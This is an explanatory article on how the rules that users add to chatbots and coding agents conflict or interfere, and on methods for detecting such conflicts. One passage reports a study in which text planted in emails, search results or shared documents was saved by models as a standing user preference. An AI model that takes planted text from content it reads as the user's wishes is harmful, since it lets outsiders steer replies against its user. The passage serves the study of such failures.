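# Conflicts and interference among the principles users add to a chatbot

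## How a list of chatbot principles grows, and how its entries can clash

People can customise a chatbot without programming by writing short rules, called principles, in ordinary language. A chatbot's principle list is the principles in force for it, in the order the model reads them. Most principles make sense when they are written, but they may still fail to work together. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a user-study participant, P2, who was setting up a holiday-planning bot. When he asked for dog-friendly hotels in the San Francisco Bay Area and got only three, he wrote the principle "Provide >= 10 recommendations." Later in the conversation he asked which of several places it recommended, and the bot went through the merits of them all. He wanted a decision, so he added: "If I ask for a recommendation, give \*1\* recommendation only." From then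 on the bot alternated between the two principles.

### How a principle reaches the model

ConstitutionMaker is a web tool from Google Research for building chatbots from such rules. The user names the bot and describes its purpose. Each time the user sends a message, the software assembles a new prompt, the text given to a language model to generate a reply. The prompt contains the bot's description, the current principles and the conversation so far, ending with the latest message.

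Adding or deleting a principle doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A new principle therefore takes effect in the next reply and stops applying as soon as the user deletes it. The drawback is that the principle is only one sentence among others, and nothing outside the model enforces it. In Constitutional AI, the 2022 training method from which the tool takes its vocabulary, a model by contrast rewrites replies that break the principles, and the developers train the model on the rewritten replies.

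When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the most text the model can read at once, ConstitutionMaker drops the oldest turns and keeps the principles. This can remove facts that the principles depend on. For example, a bot told to learn a traveller's budget before suggesting anything could lose the message that gave the budget and ask for it again.

Before building the full tool, Petridis and colleagues watched eight designers and software engineers write principles for bots they chose themselves, among them a chemistry tutor and a game master for role-playing games. They collected and sorted 79 principles. Unconditional principles apply at every turn. They give the bot a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), keep it to a topic, or fix the form of its replies ("Limit responses to 20 words"). Conditional principles apply only when the conversation or the bot's upcoming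 reply meets some condition. One participant's food bot had to recommend a different cuisine whenever the user mentioned what they had eaten the night before. Another principle required replies that list suggestions to use running text instead of bullet points. Some conditional principles take several turns to carry out, such as an instruction for a travel agent bot to ask its questions one by one.

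An unconditional principle is always active, so it eventually applies alongside every other principle in the list, usually within a few messages. A conflict between two conditional principles can go unnoticed for months, until a conversation triggers both.

### What happened when people built lists by giving feedback

ConstitutionMaker shows three candidate replies at every turn and gives the user three ways to convert a reaction into a principle. With kudos, the user picks a reply they like and chooses one of three machine-written reasons why it is good, or types their own. Critique works the same way for a reply they dislike. With rewrite, the user edits the reply, and a model infers a principle from the difference between the two versions. The user can edit the resulting principle before moving on.

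The main study had 14 participants, all professionals at a large technology company who had written at least a few prompts before. Each participant used the full version of the tool for 20 minutes and a stripped-down version for another 20. The stripped-down version showed one reply at a time and left participants to write their principles by hand. One bot planned holidays and the other planned meals, and the researchers balanced which bot went with which version. They encouraged participants to write at least ten principles per bot, but participants averaged 6.78 with the full version and 4.42 with the stripped-down one. Participants rated the full version much less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.21 on a seven-point scale), and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

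Of the 95 principles that people wrote with the full tool, 40 began as kudos, 28 as critiques and 13 as rewrites, and participants typed the other 14 themselves. Without these aids, people mostly wrote a rule when the bot had gone wrong. As P8 put it, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me." Kudos encouraged people to also write down things the bot was already doing, and the lists were 50% longer than those written without the aids.

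A principle can backfire even when it doesn't conflict with any other. P7's holiday bot asked several sensible questions without being told to, and P7 gave kudos for the one about money. The tool turned this into the principle "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options," and the bot then asked only about the budget. Under the stripped-down version, the typical fault was vagueness. P11 wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" but meant that the bot should ask about diet and allergies before planning any meals. Principles that vague often didn't change the replies.

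Participants wrote directly conflicting principles in both conditions, and P2 was using the version without aids. Petridis and colleagues attribute the conflicts to feedback given turn by turn. Participants kept switching between acting as the end user, who wants something now, and acting as the designer, who sets rules for every future conversation. Each of P2's rules was a reasonable response to one moment, but was written as if it applied to all of them. P8 suggested going through a whole conversation before writing any principles. The idea is sensible, but the study didn't test it, and the paper gives no count of conflicts for comparison.

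The paper ends with two further warnings. The first is that the model might "forget" to apply older principles as the list lengthens. This warning concerns the models of 2023 and comes from earlier work on prompting; the researchers did not measure how adherence changes with the length of the list. The second is that more principles make it harder for people to see how they affect the conversation as a whole. P14 noticed that hers belonged to different parts of a conversation and were hard to relate to one another as a flat list, and some participants wanted diagrams or sliders instead of sentences.

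### The same lists in current products

A great many people now keep something like ConstitutionMaker's list of principles, though few have used ConstitutionMaker itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text field that applies to all of a user's chats, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. At sixty characters a rule, those limits allow 25 rules and about 80. ChatGPT also has saved memories, which are details it stores at the user's request or on its own. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the older form of memory is an explicit list of items, while the newer form is a broader summary that the system keeps updating. Custom instructions directly tell ChatGPT how to respond, whereas the system selects which remembered information is relevant to a given reply.

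Coding agents have their own version of these principles in rule files, which are stored with a project's code and tell the agent how to work on it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session as "context, not enforced configuration." Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when you type a correction that you also typed last session. Rules can also be tied to a file path, so that they load only when the agent touches matching files. Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. P2 saw much the same thing with his holiday bot.

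*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) groups these files with chatbot memories and the rules of the code editor Cursor as "intent specifications", which are plain-language lists of what a person wants that both the person and the AI can read. The similarity is useful because rule files, unlike private chatbot settings, leave a public history of edits.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, used that history to follow 247,694 individual instructions through 1,867 code repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file held 39 at its last recorded version. Instructions were rarely deleted one at a time. About two thirds of all disappearances happened in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. The 52 files that he followed through such a rewrite then grew faster than before,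 by 4.8% per saved change compared with 2.8%.

Chakrabarti attributes the pattern to forgetting. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one is risky unless you remember why it is there, and people forget over time. His data fit this account, since the older an instruction is, the less likely anyone is to remove it. If people were clearing out stale rules, one would expect the opposite. The evidence is correlational, and it comes from software projects, where several people and sometimes the agents themselves edit the same file. A meal-planning bot has fewer people editing its instructions, but they are just as likely to forget why a line was added.

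Some teams deliberately design their rule lists to grow. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a procedure in which an engineer who receives a code review comment asks whether the same mistake could plausibly recur in a different context. If so, the comment becomes a rule. The rule set only grows, so the procedure includes a periodic check for redundant entries.

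P2 wrote his own rules, but a list can also acquire entries that its owner never chose to make permanent. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports experiments with models that save notes about their users. In one control condition, the user asked once for a two-line summary, and nothing else in the conversation called for brevity. The model GLM-5.3 Flash still saved a standing preference for short answers in 45% of those episodes. As with P2's ten hotels, a request about one reply became a rule about every reply. The experimenters also planted a line about a preference for short answers in a forwarded email, a search result or a shared document, and Gemini and DeepSeek models saved it in 98 to 100% of episodes.

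### A travel bot's list

An invented list makes the ways in which principles can clash easier to follow. Suppose that someone runs a bot that helps people plan trips, and that over some weeks they have accumulated these ten principles:

1. Ask the budget before suggesting anything.
2. Give at least ten suggestions.
3. When asked for a recommendation, give exactly one.
4. Stay under 60 words.
5. Say why each suggestion suits the traveller.
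6. Be warm and informal.
7. Use a friendly, relaxed tone.
8. Ask at most one question per reply.
9. Learn dates, party size and diet before suggesting anything.
10. If children are travelling, mention an activity for them.

None of them is odd taken singly. Principles 2 and 3 are P2's two rules, lightly reworded, and principle 1 is close to P7's.

To say exactly how they relate, take a situation *s* to be everything that the next reply has to respond to: the bot's job and the conversation up to the traveller's latest message. A principle *i* then has a condition, *Cᵢ(s)*, which is either true or false in that situation. For an unconditional principle it is always true. The principle also has a set of acceptable replies, *Rᵢ(s)*, which contains every reply that would satisfy it. A group of two or more principles is in conflict in situation *s* when all their conditions hold and no reply belongs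 to all their acceptable sets. For two principles *i* and *j*:

*Cᵢ(s)* and *Cⱼ(s)* are both true, and *Rᵢ(s)* ∩ *Rⱼ(s)* = ∅.

Under this definition, whether principles conflict depends on both the principles and the situation. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of instructions with contradictions planted in them, applies the simpler test of whether an instruction contains constraints "which cannot be satisfied simultaneously." That is enough for a single self-contained request. A test for a standing list must also consider the situation, because principles 2 and 3 don't conflict until somebody asks for a recommendation.

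Different rules can also apply to different parts of a reply. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the policies that organisations write for their chatbots. It splits each rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the reply it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). In one example, one policy allows product descriptions and another prohibits personalised medical advice, and a customer asks about a product and their own health in a single message. The two policies look opposed, but they don't conflict, because a partial answer that describes the product and leaves out the advice satisfies both.

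The definition is of no use on the travel bot if a reply can satisfy the principles by suggesting nothing. Principle 5 concerns suggestions, so a reply without any satisfies it trivially, and a bot that never made any would follow most of the list. But the bot's job is to help plan trips. In the tests that follow, the traveller has already answered the preliminary questions and now wants suggestions, so a reply that offers none counts as a failure.

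### Conflicts, exceptions and duplicates in the list

Principles 2 and 3 conflict when the traveller asks, "Which town would you recommend?" Principle 2 accepts only replies with ten or more suggestions, and principle 3 accepts only replies with one, so no reply satisfies both.

Most human readers would resolve this conflict by treating principle 3 as an exception to principle 2. The chatbot would give ten suggestions in general, but only one when the traveller wants a decision. An exception is a principle that has a narrower condition than another principle, requires something the broader one would forbid, and replaces the broader one whenever the narrower condition holds. This reading implicitly adds "unless the traveller has asked for a recommendation" to the condition of principle 2, so the two principles never apply at the same time and no longer conflict. The replies that satisfy each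 principle stay the same.

This isn't explicit in the wording of either principle, and the boundary is blurry. A user who asks "Can you recommend some quiet towns near Porto?" is explicitly asking for a recommendation, but plainly wants several. A model that treats that request as falling under principle 3 at one turn and principle 2 at the next will do what P2's bot did.

Such uncertainty is common. Vaithilingam and colleagues note that human annotators frequently disagree over whether two sentences contradict each other, often because it is unclear whether the sentences refer to the same context. They gave their own conflict detector a third label, "ambiguous", for such cases. Principles 3 and 10 may be another. Suppose a family asks for one recommendation, and the bot proposes Copenhagen and mentions the aquarium for the children. If the aquarium counts as a second suggestion rather than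 a detail of the first, the two principles conflict whenever children are travelling, and only the author of the list can decide which it is.

Principles 2, 4 and 5 conflict in a different way, because any two of them can be followed together but all three can't. Ten bare place names fit easily under 60 words, ten suggestions with reasons are possible in a longer answer, and a single suggestion with its reason stays well under the limit. But fitting ten suggestions with reasons into 60 words leaves six words to name each place and explain why it suits this particular traveller. "Porto" takes one word, and "because you wanted somewhere walkable with good vegetarian food" takes nine. This is a joint conflict, meaning a conflict among three or more principles where every smaller group can be satisfied. Someone who checks the list two principles at a time will miss it, since all three pairs pass.

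How firm the conflict is depends on what counts as a reason. A telegraphic list ("Porto: walkable, vegetarian-friendly") might just fit under the limit, if whoever wrote principle 5 would accept it. But it would hardly be warm and informal, so the conflict would shift to principle 6. In general, whether a length limit conflicts with a demand for content depends on how generously one reads the demand.

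*VCIFBench* (2026) suggests that both halves of this example occur with current models. It tests how well models follow complex instructions about videos, which differ from a chatbot's principle list, but its conflict set uses the same idea of a minimal group. The set contains 70 conflicts between two constraints and 30 among three, and removing any one constraint from a conflict makes the rest satisfiable. These counts reflect the benchmark's design and don't estimate how often people write joint conflicts. In the benchmark's ordinary instructions, which contain no deliberate contradictions, limits on length and count were among the constraints that became less reliable when combined with others. When an instruction also required certain content, models tended either to exceed the limit to fit everything in or to meet it by leaving something out. A travel bot following principles 2, 4 and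 5 faces the same choice whenever the traveller asks for ideas, and the traveller will see either long replies or bare lists, with no sign that the bot has broken a principle.

Principle A is a duplicate of principle B if B applies wherever A does and every reply that satisfies B also satisfies A. Principles 6 and 7, "Be warm and informal" and "Use a friendly, relaxed tone", are duplicates for practical purposes, though a relaxed reply might not be especially warm. Duplication can also run in only one direction. If the author added "Stay under 40 words", principle 4 would become a duplicate of it, since any reply under 40 words is also under 60. The new principle would not be a duplicate of principle 4, because a 50-word reply would satisfy principle 4 but break the new one.

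Removing a duplicate principle doesn't change which replies are acceptable, as long as the other copy stays. Chakrabarti points out that this defeats the obvious way of auditing a list, which is to remove one principle at a time and see whether the replies change. If principles 6 and 7 both require a friendly tone, the tone stays friendly when either one is removed alone, so each looks unnecessary. If both are then deleted because of those tests, the friendly tone may be lost.

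### Principles that are compatible and still get in each other's way

Principles 1, 8 and 9 do not conflict. Before the bot suggests anything, principle 1 requires it to learn the budget, and principle 9 requires it to learn the dates, party size and diet. Principle 8 allows it one question per reply. The bot can satisfy all three at every turn by asking about one of the missing items. But a traveller who opens with "Somewhere warm in March?" and volunteers nothing further may have to answer four questions before the first suggestion, or five if the dates need a follow-up.

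Conflict as defined above occurs within one reply in one situation, so a problem spread over a conversation doesn't count. The list is therefore consistent, even though the bot's delay in making suggestions is tiresome. If the author got impatient and added "Make a suggestion in your first reply", that principle would create a true conflict at the first turn, because principles 1 and 9 forbid any suggestion at that point.

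Compatible principles can also weaken each other in a way that shows up in single replies. Suppose that the travel bot mentions an activity for the children, as principle 10 requires, in 92 of every 100 replies where it should. The author then adds principle 4, the 60-word limit, and the figure drops to 80. Nothing about the limit makes the activity impossible, since "and the kids will love the aquarium" takes seven words. The model simply leaves it out more often. This is interference, a fall in how often the bot follows one principle when the author adds another, compatible one:

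interference of *B* with *A* = (adherence to *A* without *B* in the list) − (adherence to *A* with *B* in the list).

Here the interference of principle 4 with principle 10 is 92 − 80, or 12 percentage points. A negative result would mean that the new principle helps the old one. Both figures count only replies to which *A* applies. But adding *B* can change the course of a conversation, for instance by delaying all suggestions, so that *A* applies at different moments. For a fair comparison, both versions of the bot need to receive the same conversation up to the same point.

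Conflict and interference can look the same from outside, because in both cases the bot often fails to follow a principle it used to follow. They need different treatment, since a conflict means some principle has to give way however good the model is, whereas interference means the model is failing to find a reply that would satisfy them all.

Other writers use the word differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, define it through what a reply achieves. Let *S(Cⱼ, y)* be a score between 0 and 1 for how well a reply *y* satisfies constraint *Cⱼ*. Constraint *Cᵢ* interferes with *Cⱼ* when

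E[*S(Cⱼ, y)* | *S(Cᵢ, y)* ≥ τ] < E[*S(Cⱼ, y)*],

that is, when replies that satisfy *Cᵢ* to at least a threshold τ do worse on *Cⱼ* than replies do on average. One can estimate this from a batch of replies to a single prompt, without taking any principle out, which is convenient. But it measures the effect of satisfying a constraint, whereas someone who maintains a list wants to know the effect of adding one. Imagine a long principle that the model almost never obeys but that distracts it from its neighbours. Taking it out would reveal the damage. The conditional formula could miss it, because there are hardly any replies that satisfy the principle to condition on. Zhao and colleagues also describe interference as a "perceived conflict" and so do not separate cases where no good reply exists from cases where the model overlooks one. Chakrabarti's usage is closer to the one here: he takes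 interference to mean that adding an instruction lowers success on other constraints, though in his model it is an assumption and not a finding.

*Remembered as Brief* shows that one added line can have such an effect. The experiments compared replies with and without a single stored preference, "prefers short, simple answers", and counted how often the reply left out information critical to the user's decision. For the Gemini model, the share of such replies rose from 16% to 64%. It roughly tripled for the four others, from lower starting points; GPT-6 Luna, the least affected, went from 4% to 12%. No principle in the prompt asked for critical information, so this is not quite interference between two entries in a list, but it is close enough to worry the author of principle 4. No line in the prompt tells the model to keep doing what it would do by default.

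Liu, Hu and colleagues found that 47.6% of 1,000 hand-labelled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one policy. They then built test requests that each involved two or more policies, and simpler requests that each involved just one of the same policies. Five models made errors on 2 to 4% of the simple requests and 16 to 49% of the combined ones. Part of that gap is expected, because a reply with more requirements has more chances to fail. The combined requests involved about two and a half policies on average, so independent failures at the simple rate would produce errors of roughly 6 to 10%. The rest must come from handling the policies together. Request length does not seem to explain it, because the shortest and longest combined requests had similar error rates.

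These bots had all their policies in the prompt throughout, and the number of policies each request activated varied. The comparison therefore doesn't measure interference in the exact sense, but it does show that testing principles one at a time can make a list seem to work much better than it does.

The closest evidence on a rule like principle 8 comes from classrooms. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations with 217 chatbots that teachers had configured in plain language. In 21% of the 900 conversations with intended users, the bot overloaded students with several questions at once. The study then added a layer of prompts to ten of the bots, including one that told the bot to request one contribution at a time, and randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or modified versions. The share of conversations in which the bot asked several questions at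 once fell from 27.7% to 1.1%, but the share in which it gave away the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

The rise is about four conversations in a hundred, which could be chance. The added layer also changed several things at once, so the rise can't be attributed to any single instruction. The researchers suspect a trade-off in which limiting the bot's questions makes it tend to answer sooner. If they are right, the travel bot could show two problems under principles 1, 8 and 9. It may ask its four questions one at a time, which takes four turns, or it may ask only one and then start suggesting hotels.

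## Finding conflicts in the list

P2 noticed that his two rules conflicted because the bot swung back and forth between them. Many conflicts are harder to see. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposed personas, and the models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of direct checks but stated it in only 22% of ordinary replies. Users therefore have to look for conflicts in their lists. They can ask a model about the whole list, compare principles two at a time, compare each new principle with related entries, or run fixed checks on the wording.

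### Asking a model about the whole list

The quickest procedure is to paste all the principles into a single request and ask the model whether any of them contradict each other. Because the request includes all the travel bot's principles, the model may detect the joint conflict among principles 2, 4 and 5.

*ConInstruct* tested whether models can answer this kind of question. Its researchers wrote 100 requests by hand, such as for emails, stories and plans, and had GPT-4o add six kinds of constraint to each: content, keywords, set phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote further constraints that each contradicted an existing one. Six of the nine conflict types are between two constraints of the same kind, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least 10 sentences". The other three are between constraints of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required style. Annotators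 corrected the results. The researchers then added one contradictory constraint at a time to the end of a request, which gave 864 requests with a single conflict, and mixed these with the 100 that had none. The models only had to answer yes or no.

The score was F1, which combines recall (the share of real conflicts that the detector flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are real):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

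DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest averages, at 91.5% and 87.3%. Conflicts across kinds were harder to detect than conflicts within a kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 92.7% within kinds to 74.6% across them, and the open model Qwen2.5-32B fell from 82.2% to 57.7%. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3.5 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 1.4. None of the cross-kind types sets a length limit against a demand for content, so the benchmark provides little evidence about principles 2, 4 and 5.

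A detector with a high F1 can also raise many false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the same 88.5% on five of the nine conflict types. With 100 conflicting requests and 100 clean ones, a detector gets that score if it catches every conflict but also flags 26 clean requests. The benchmark reused the same clean requests for every type, and 26 false alarms fit the model's scores on the other four types too. In a separate test, the researchers told four older models to check for conflicts before doing the task and to ask for clarification if they found one. The models asked for clarification on 22 to 53% of the requests that had nothing wrong with them.

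The person writing a list also needs the model to name the conflict, because a model can answer yes without having found the right one. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, tested this by giving three Claude models ten short programming tasks, each with one planted conflict between its rules. In summaries of their work, the models named the conflict in 25 of 30 cases, and Opus, when asked without tools, named it in 81 of 90 replies. In one task, about a loyalty-points scheme, no model named it in any summary or reply. For a short list of explicit rules, then, the single question is a good place to start.

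Giving a model the whole text and asking it to find conflicts works much less well on long documents. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for conflicts among the 405 rules they counted in OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company's models should behave. They gave Claude Opus 5 the whole text in a single prompt and ran it five times. It reported 16 conflicts, and two human reviewers rejected all of them. A coding agent with the same text reported nine, which the reviewers also rejected. Often the model had picked two passages that seemed opposed and missed a nearby exception. Another procedure found five real conflicts in the document.

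A chatbot's list is far shorter than the Model Spec, but nobody has measured at what length, between ten rules and 405, asking about the whole list at once stops being useful. Vaithilingam and colleagues cite earlier work on software requirements in which this approach handled only short documents, but that work used models that are now old.

### Comparing principles two at a time

Pairwise comparison keeps each question small. The model receives two principles and the bot's purpose, and outputs whether the principles could conflict in any situation. If the answer is yes, the author knows which two principles to look at.

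A list of *n* principles has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for the travel bot and 780 for a list of forty. Each question is short, so checking even 780 pairs is practical, and the author only has to check the full list once. Adding a fortieth principle to a list already checked creates 39 new pairs to compare.

Checking principles in pairs can flag a conflict that another principle in the list resolves. Principles 2 and 3 look contradictory side by side, but they wouldn't be if the list had an eleventh principle that rules about recommendations override rules about suggestions in general. Pairwise checks can also miss conflicts that arise only among three or more principles. Principles 2, 4 and 5 conflict as a group, though each pair passes the check.

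Checking every triple of principles would catch that case, but it requires more checks. Ten principles make 120 triples, and forty make 9,880. It would also miss any conflict that appears only when four or more principles are combined.

A faster way to find joint conflicts is to start with the whole list and shrink it. Suppose the traveller has answered the preliminary questions and wants ideas. The first question is whether any reply could satisfy all ten principles. If not, the next is whether any reply could satisfy the list without principle 1. The nine remaining principles still can't all be satisfied, so principle 1 has no part in the conflict and stays out. Removing principle 2 makes a good reply possible, so principle 2 goes back in. After one pass through the list, only principles 2, 4 and 5 are left. This took eleven questions, whereas checking every triple would have taken 120.

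*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a faster version of the same idea, a 2004 algorithm called QuickXplain, which sets aside half of the items at a time instead of one. A language model answers each question about whether a group of items is consistent. For a conflict among *k* of *n* items, the number of questions grows roughly with *k* × log *n*, so a longer list adds few questions as long as the conflict is small.

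They tested it on factual claims, not on rules for a chatbot. One test set had about 28 claims per example, including a few contradictions, and the aim was to remove the contradictions and keep everything else. Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept when it did this in one go, compared with 97% when QuickXplain chose the questions. On a second test set, the model did slightly better in one go, 98% against 96%. The contradictions in the first set were all between two claims, so the result shows that shrinking is good at locating conflicts, but not that it finds those that arise only among three or more claims.

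Shrinking returns one conflict per run, so the author has to fix it and start again. It covers only the situation in the question, and one wrong answer during the run can leave the author with the wrong group of principles.

### Retrieving the entries related to a new principle

Most lists grow by one entry at a time, so a tool can compare each new entry with only the entries it might affect. SemanticCommit, which Vaithilingam and colleagues built for intent specifications, works this way. A model first picks out the things that each existing entry mentions, and the software links them in a knowledge graph, a network in which every node also records which entry it came from. When the user adds or changes an entry, the software ranks the existing entries by relevance using PageRank, an algorithm that scores the nodes of a network by their connections. A model then reads the highest-ranked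 entries and decides which conflict with the change.

A model makes the final decision and can draw on general knowledge to do so. In one example, the list holds what an investment assistant remembers about a student who has just bought cryptocurrency. The tool flagged an entry saying that the student likes Warren Buffett's investment strategies. The entry doesn't mention cryptocurrency, but Buffett is well known for avoiding it.

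The researchers made four small benchmarks: two game design documents, a fictional student's financial memories, and a set of rules for the Cursor code editor. Each list had 30 to 65 entries. They prepared 78 changes to the lists, each typically conflicting with two to four existing entries. Using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they compared SemanticCommit with two simpler methods. One gave the model every entry at once and asked which ones conflicted with the change. The other, based on an earlier tool called InkSync, asked the model for the necessary edits without a separate step for finding conflicts.

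SemanticCommit's recall was 1.6 times that of the whole-list method and 2.2 times that of InkSync. Its precision was 1.6 times lower than that of the whole-list method, and the two had the same F1. On these benchmarks, retrieval found more real conflicts but also flagged more false ones. It is unclear whether that still holds, since both models date from 2024 and current models can process a list of 65 short rules much more easily.

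Retrieval takes little compute for each addition, because the model reads a handful of entries instead of forty. But it can't find a conflict between two old entries, and it can't classify an entry that it doesn't retrieve. Behavioural rules are hard to retrieve because they often have no subject matter in common. "Stay under 60 words" makes it hard to follow "Say why each suggestion suits the traveller", but the two rules don't mention any of the same things. Retrieval can also miss joint conflicts. When the author adds principle 5, the tool looks for entries that conflict with it, and neither principle 2 nor principle 4 does so alone.

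To audit a long document in full, Xie and colleagues grouped related rules instead of retrieving them for each change. Comparing every pair of the 405 rules would have taken over 80,000 checks, nearly all between unrelated rules. They had a coding agent sort the rules into 45 topics, such as keeping to an output format, and merged small topics until they had 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. A model then searched each group for conflicts. This search found five real conflicts, but only one when the researchers used the document's own sections as groups, because the conflicting rules were usually in different sections. In a chatbot's list, the order in which the author wrote the principles is likely to be an even worse guide to which ones belong together.

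### Fixed checks on the wording

Some contradictions follow a pattern that an ordinary program can recognise. For example, a rule to "always use X" conflicts with a rule to "never use X" if both cover the same activity. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) applied such checks to the system prompt of the coding agent Claude Code, the standing instructions that Anthropic supplies with it. Unlike a user's list, this prompt was written by professional developers and is 1,490 lines long.

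Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one by topic and by whether it required something, prohibited something, gave advice or only provided information. Five rules then defined what to look for: a requirement that conflicts with a prohibition, overlapping instructions, unclear priority, a hidden dependency between instructions, and repeated text. Two of the rules ran as plain code, and the other three needed a language model to read the blocks.

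There are 7,700 possible checks. Mason gives a figure of about 15,680 (56 × 56 × 5), which counts every pair twice and also pairs each block with itself. The labels let the program skip pairs of blocks that have no subject in common, which left only 100 to 200 comparisons.

The analysis found 21 patterns of interference, Mason's broad term for any way instructions get in each other's way. Four were direct contradictions. A general section required the agent to always use its to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving and submitting code prohibited it. Thirteen were overlaps, where the prompt repeated a constraint two or three times in slightly different words. The other four were two unclear priorities and two hidden dependencies. According to Mason, a program could detect 20 of the 21 from the labels alone. The exception involved a planning mode that restricts the agent's file-editing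 tools and a general rule against handling files through the command line. Together they left a gap that neither rule mentions.

The figure of 20 out of 21 warrants caution because one person labelled the blocks and identified the 21 patterns, which serve as both the answer key and the reported result. Without a second labeller or an independent list of the prompt's conflicts, nobody can tell how many the checks missed. Much of the detection also happens during labelling, because once someone has marked two blocks as a requirement and a prohibition for the same tool, the checks have little left to detect.

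Mason also had a series of models read three companies' prompts freely and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings for 27 cents in fees. In October 2026 he corrected three statements about this method. His rule was to stop when three models in a row declined to continue, but he had applied it in full only to Claude Code. He had also written that human review and agreement among models guarded against invented findings, but he had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and the models couldn't confirm one another's because each was told not to repeat earlier ones. For the same reason, he now treats the claim that different models find different kinds of problem as a hypothesis. The corrections don't affect the 21 patterns, but nobody knows how many of the 152 findings are real.

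A check for "always" against "never" would find nothing in the travel bot's list, because principles 2 and 3 clash over a number. A program could compare "at least ten" with "exactly one" if the author first recorded that both numbers count suggestions. Rules like "Be warm and informal" contain very little that a program could compare.

Shashank takes fixed checks further by translating rules into logic. In one of his examples, a prompt for a product-launch email has ten instructions. Language models turned each instruction into a formal condition on the sequence of sentences, such as "a sentence about a benefit follows every sentence about a feature". A solver, a program that searches for an arrangement meeting a set of conditions, then proved in 12 seconds that no email could meet all ten conditions. The conflict involved six instructions, which together called for a greeting, three features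 and a benefit after each feature in a body of fewer than seven sentences. The greeting, features and benefits alone take seven sentences. Checking the instructions in groups of five or fewer would have missed the conflict.

A solver can also produce the situation that triggers a conflict. In the rules for an online shop's returns assistant, the solver found in 0.18 seconds that the assistant cannot follow every rule if the customer presses the "Talk to a human" button on the first turn. One rule requires the assistant to hand over at once, and another requires it to ask whether there is anything else before ending.

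The weak point is translating the requirements into formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives an example with three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. This is a joint conflict, since the first two are compatible as long as nobody makes a request. When the researchers reworded the second requirement, the language model sometimes translated it as "there will be no requests". The solver still reported a contradiction, but the mistranslation had moved it to the second and third requirements. A solver's proof applies to the formulas, so whoever wrote the requirements still has to check that the formulas match them.

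### How many alerts an author has to read

Running any of these procedures on forty short principles costs little money. Reading the results takes longer. Suppose that a list of forty contains five conflicting pairs, and that a detector compares all 780 pairs. It catches 90% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the 775 compatible pairs:

true alerts = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false alerts = 0.05 × 775 ≈ 39.

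About one alert in ten is then real, because real conflicts are rare among the pairs. On a benchmark with equal numbers of conflicting and clean cases, the same detector would have an F1 of 92%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's average on *ConInstruct*. To get as few false alerts as true ones, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. Checking all 9,880 triples at a 5% false-alarm rate would add almost 500 false alerts.

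The rates in this example are invented, but Xie and colleagues got even worse results in practice. When they gave Claude Opus 5 their groups of related rules and simply asked it to find inconsistencies, it reported 221, and the reviewers confirmed only three. An exception, a worked example or a reply that satisfied both rules usually resolved the supposed conflict.

They then required the model to support each reported conflict by describing a specific situation, explaining why no reply could satisfy both rules, and showing that nothing else in the relevant text resolved the conflict. Reports fell from 221 to 13, and confirmed conflicts rose from three to five. In one of the five, a developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for software to process automatically. One rule requires a translation without comment, and another requires the assistant to point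 out false premises.

The stricter search cost $55.62, or about $11 per confirmed conflict, and 8 of its 13 reports were still wrong. Nobody knows how many conflicts it missed, because there is no complete list of those in the Model Spec. Still, requiring a situation seems well suited to chatbot lists, because the author can paste the situation into the bot and see what happens, which is quicker than working out whether two sentences are logically compatible.

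Vaithilingam and colleagues ran two pilot studies of early versions of SemanticCommit, with five users and then four, and all of them preferred high recall to high precision. They saw a missed conflict as catastrophic but thought they could dismiss a false alert at a glance. The display may have contributed to this preference. The tool coloured the entries it flagged, and users focused on those, sometimes ignoring the others completely, so they were unlikely to spot a conflict that the tool had missed. The researchers responded by making the detector much less strict, so that it would flag more entries.

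Nine users is a small sample, but their preference makes sense for their task of adding information to an existing document. With the error rates above, adding one principle to a list of 39 produces about two false alerts, which are quick to skim. Auditing the whole list of 40 produces 39 false alerts, and someone who has dismissed thirty in a row may well dismiss a real conflict. A lenient detector is reasonable each time someone adds a principle, but an occasional audit of the whole list needs a strict one that must describe a situation where each conflict it reports would arise.

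### Why "ambiguous" is a useful verdict

Some pairs of principles have no correct yes-or-no answer. For example, whether principles 3 and 10 conflict depends on whether the aquarium counts as a second suggestion. A detector that must answer yes or no will either leave the ambiguity unreported or report a conflict that the author may not recognise as one.

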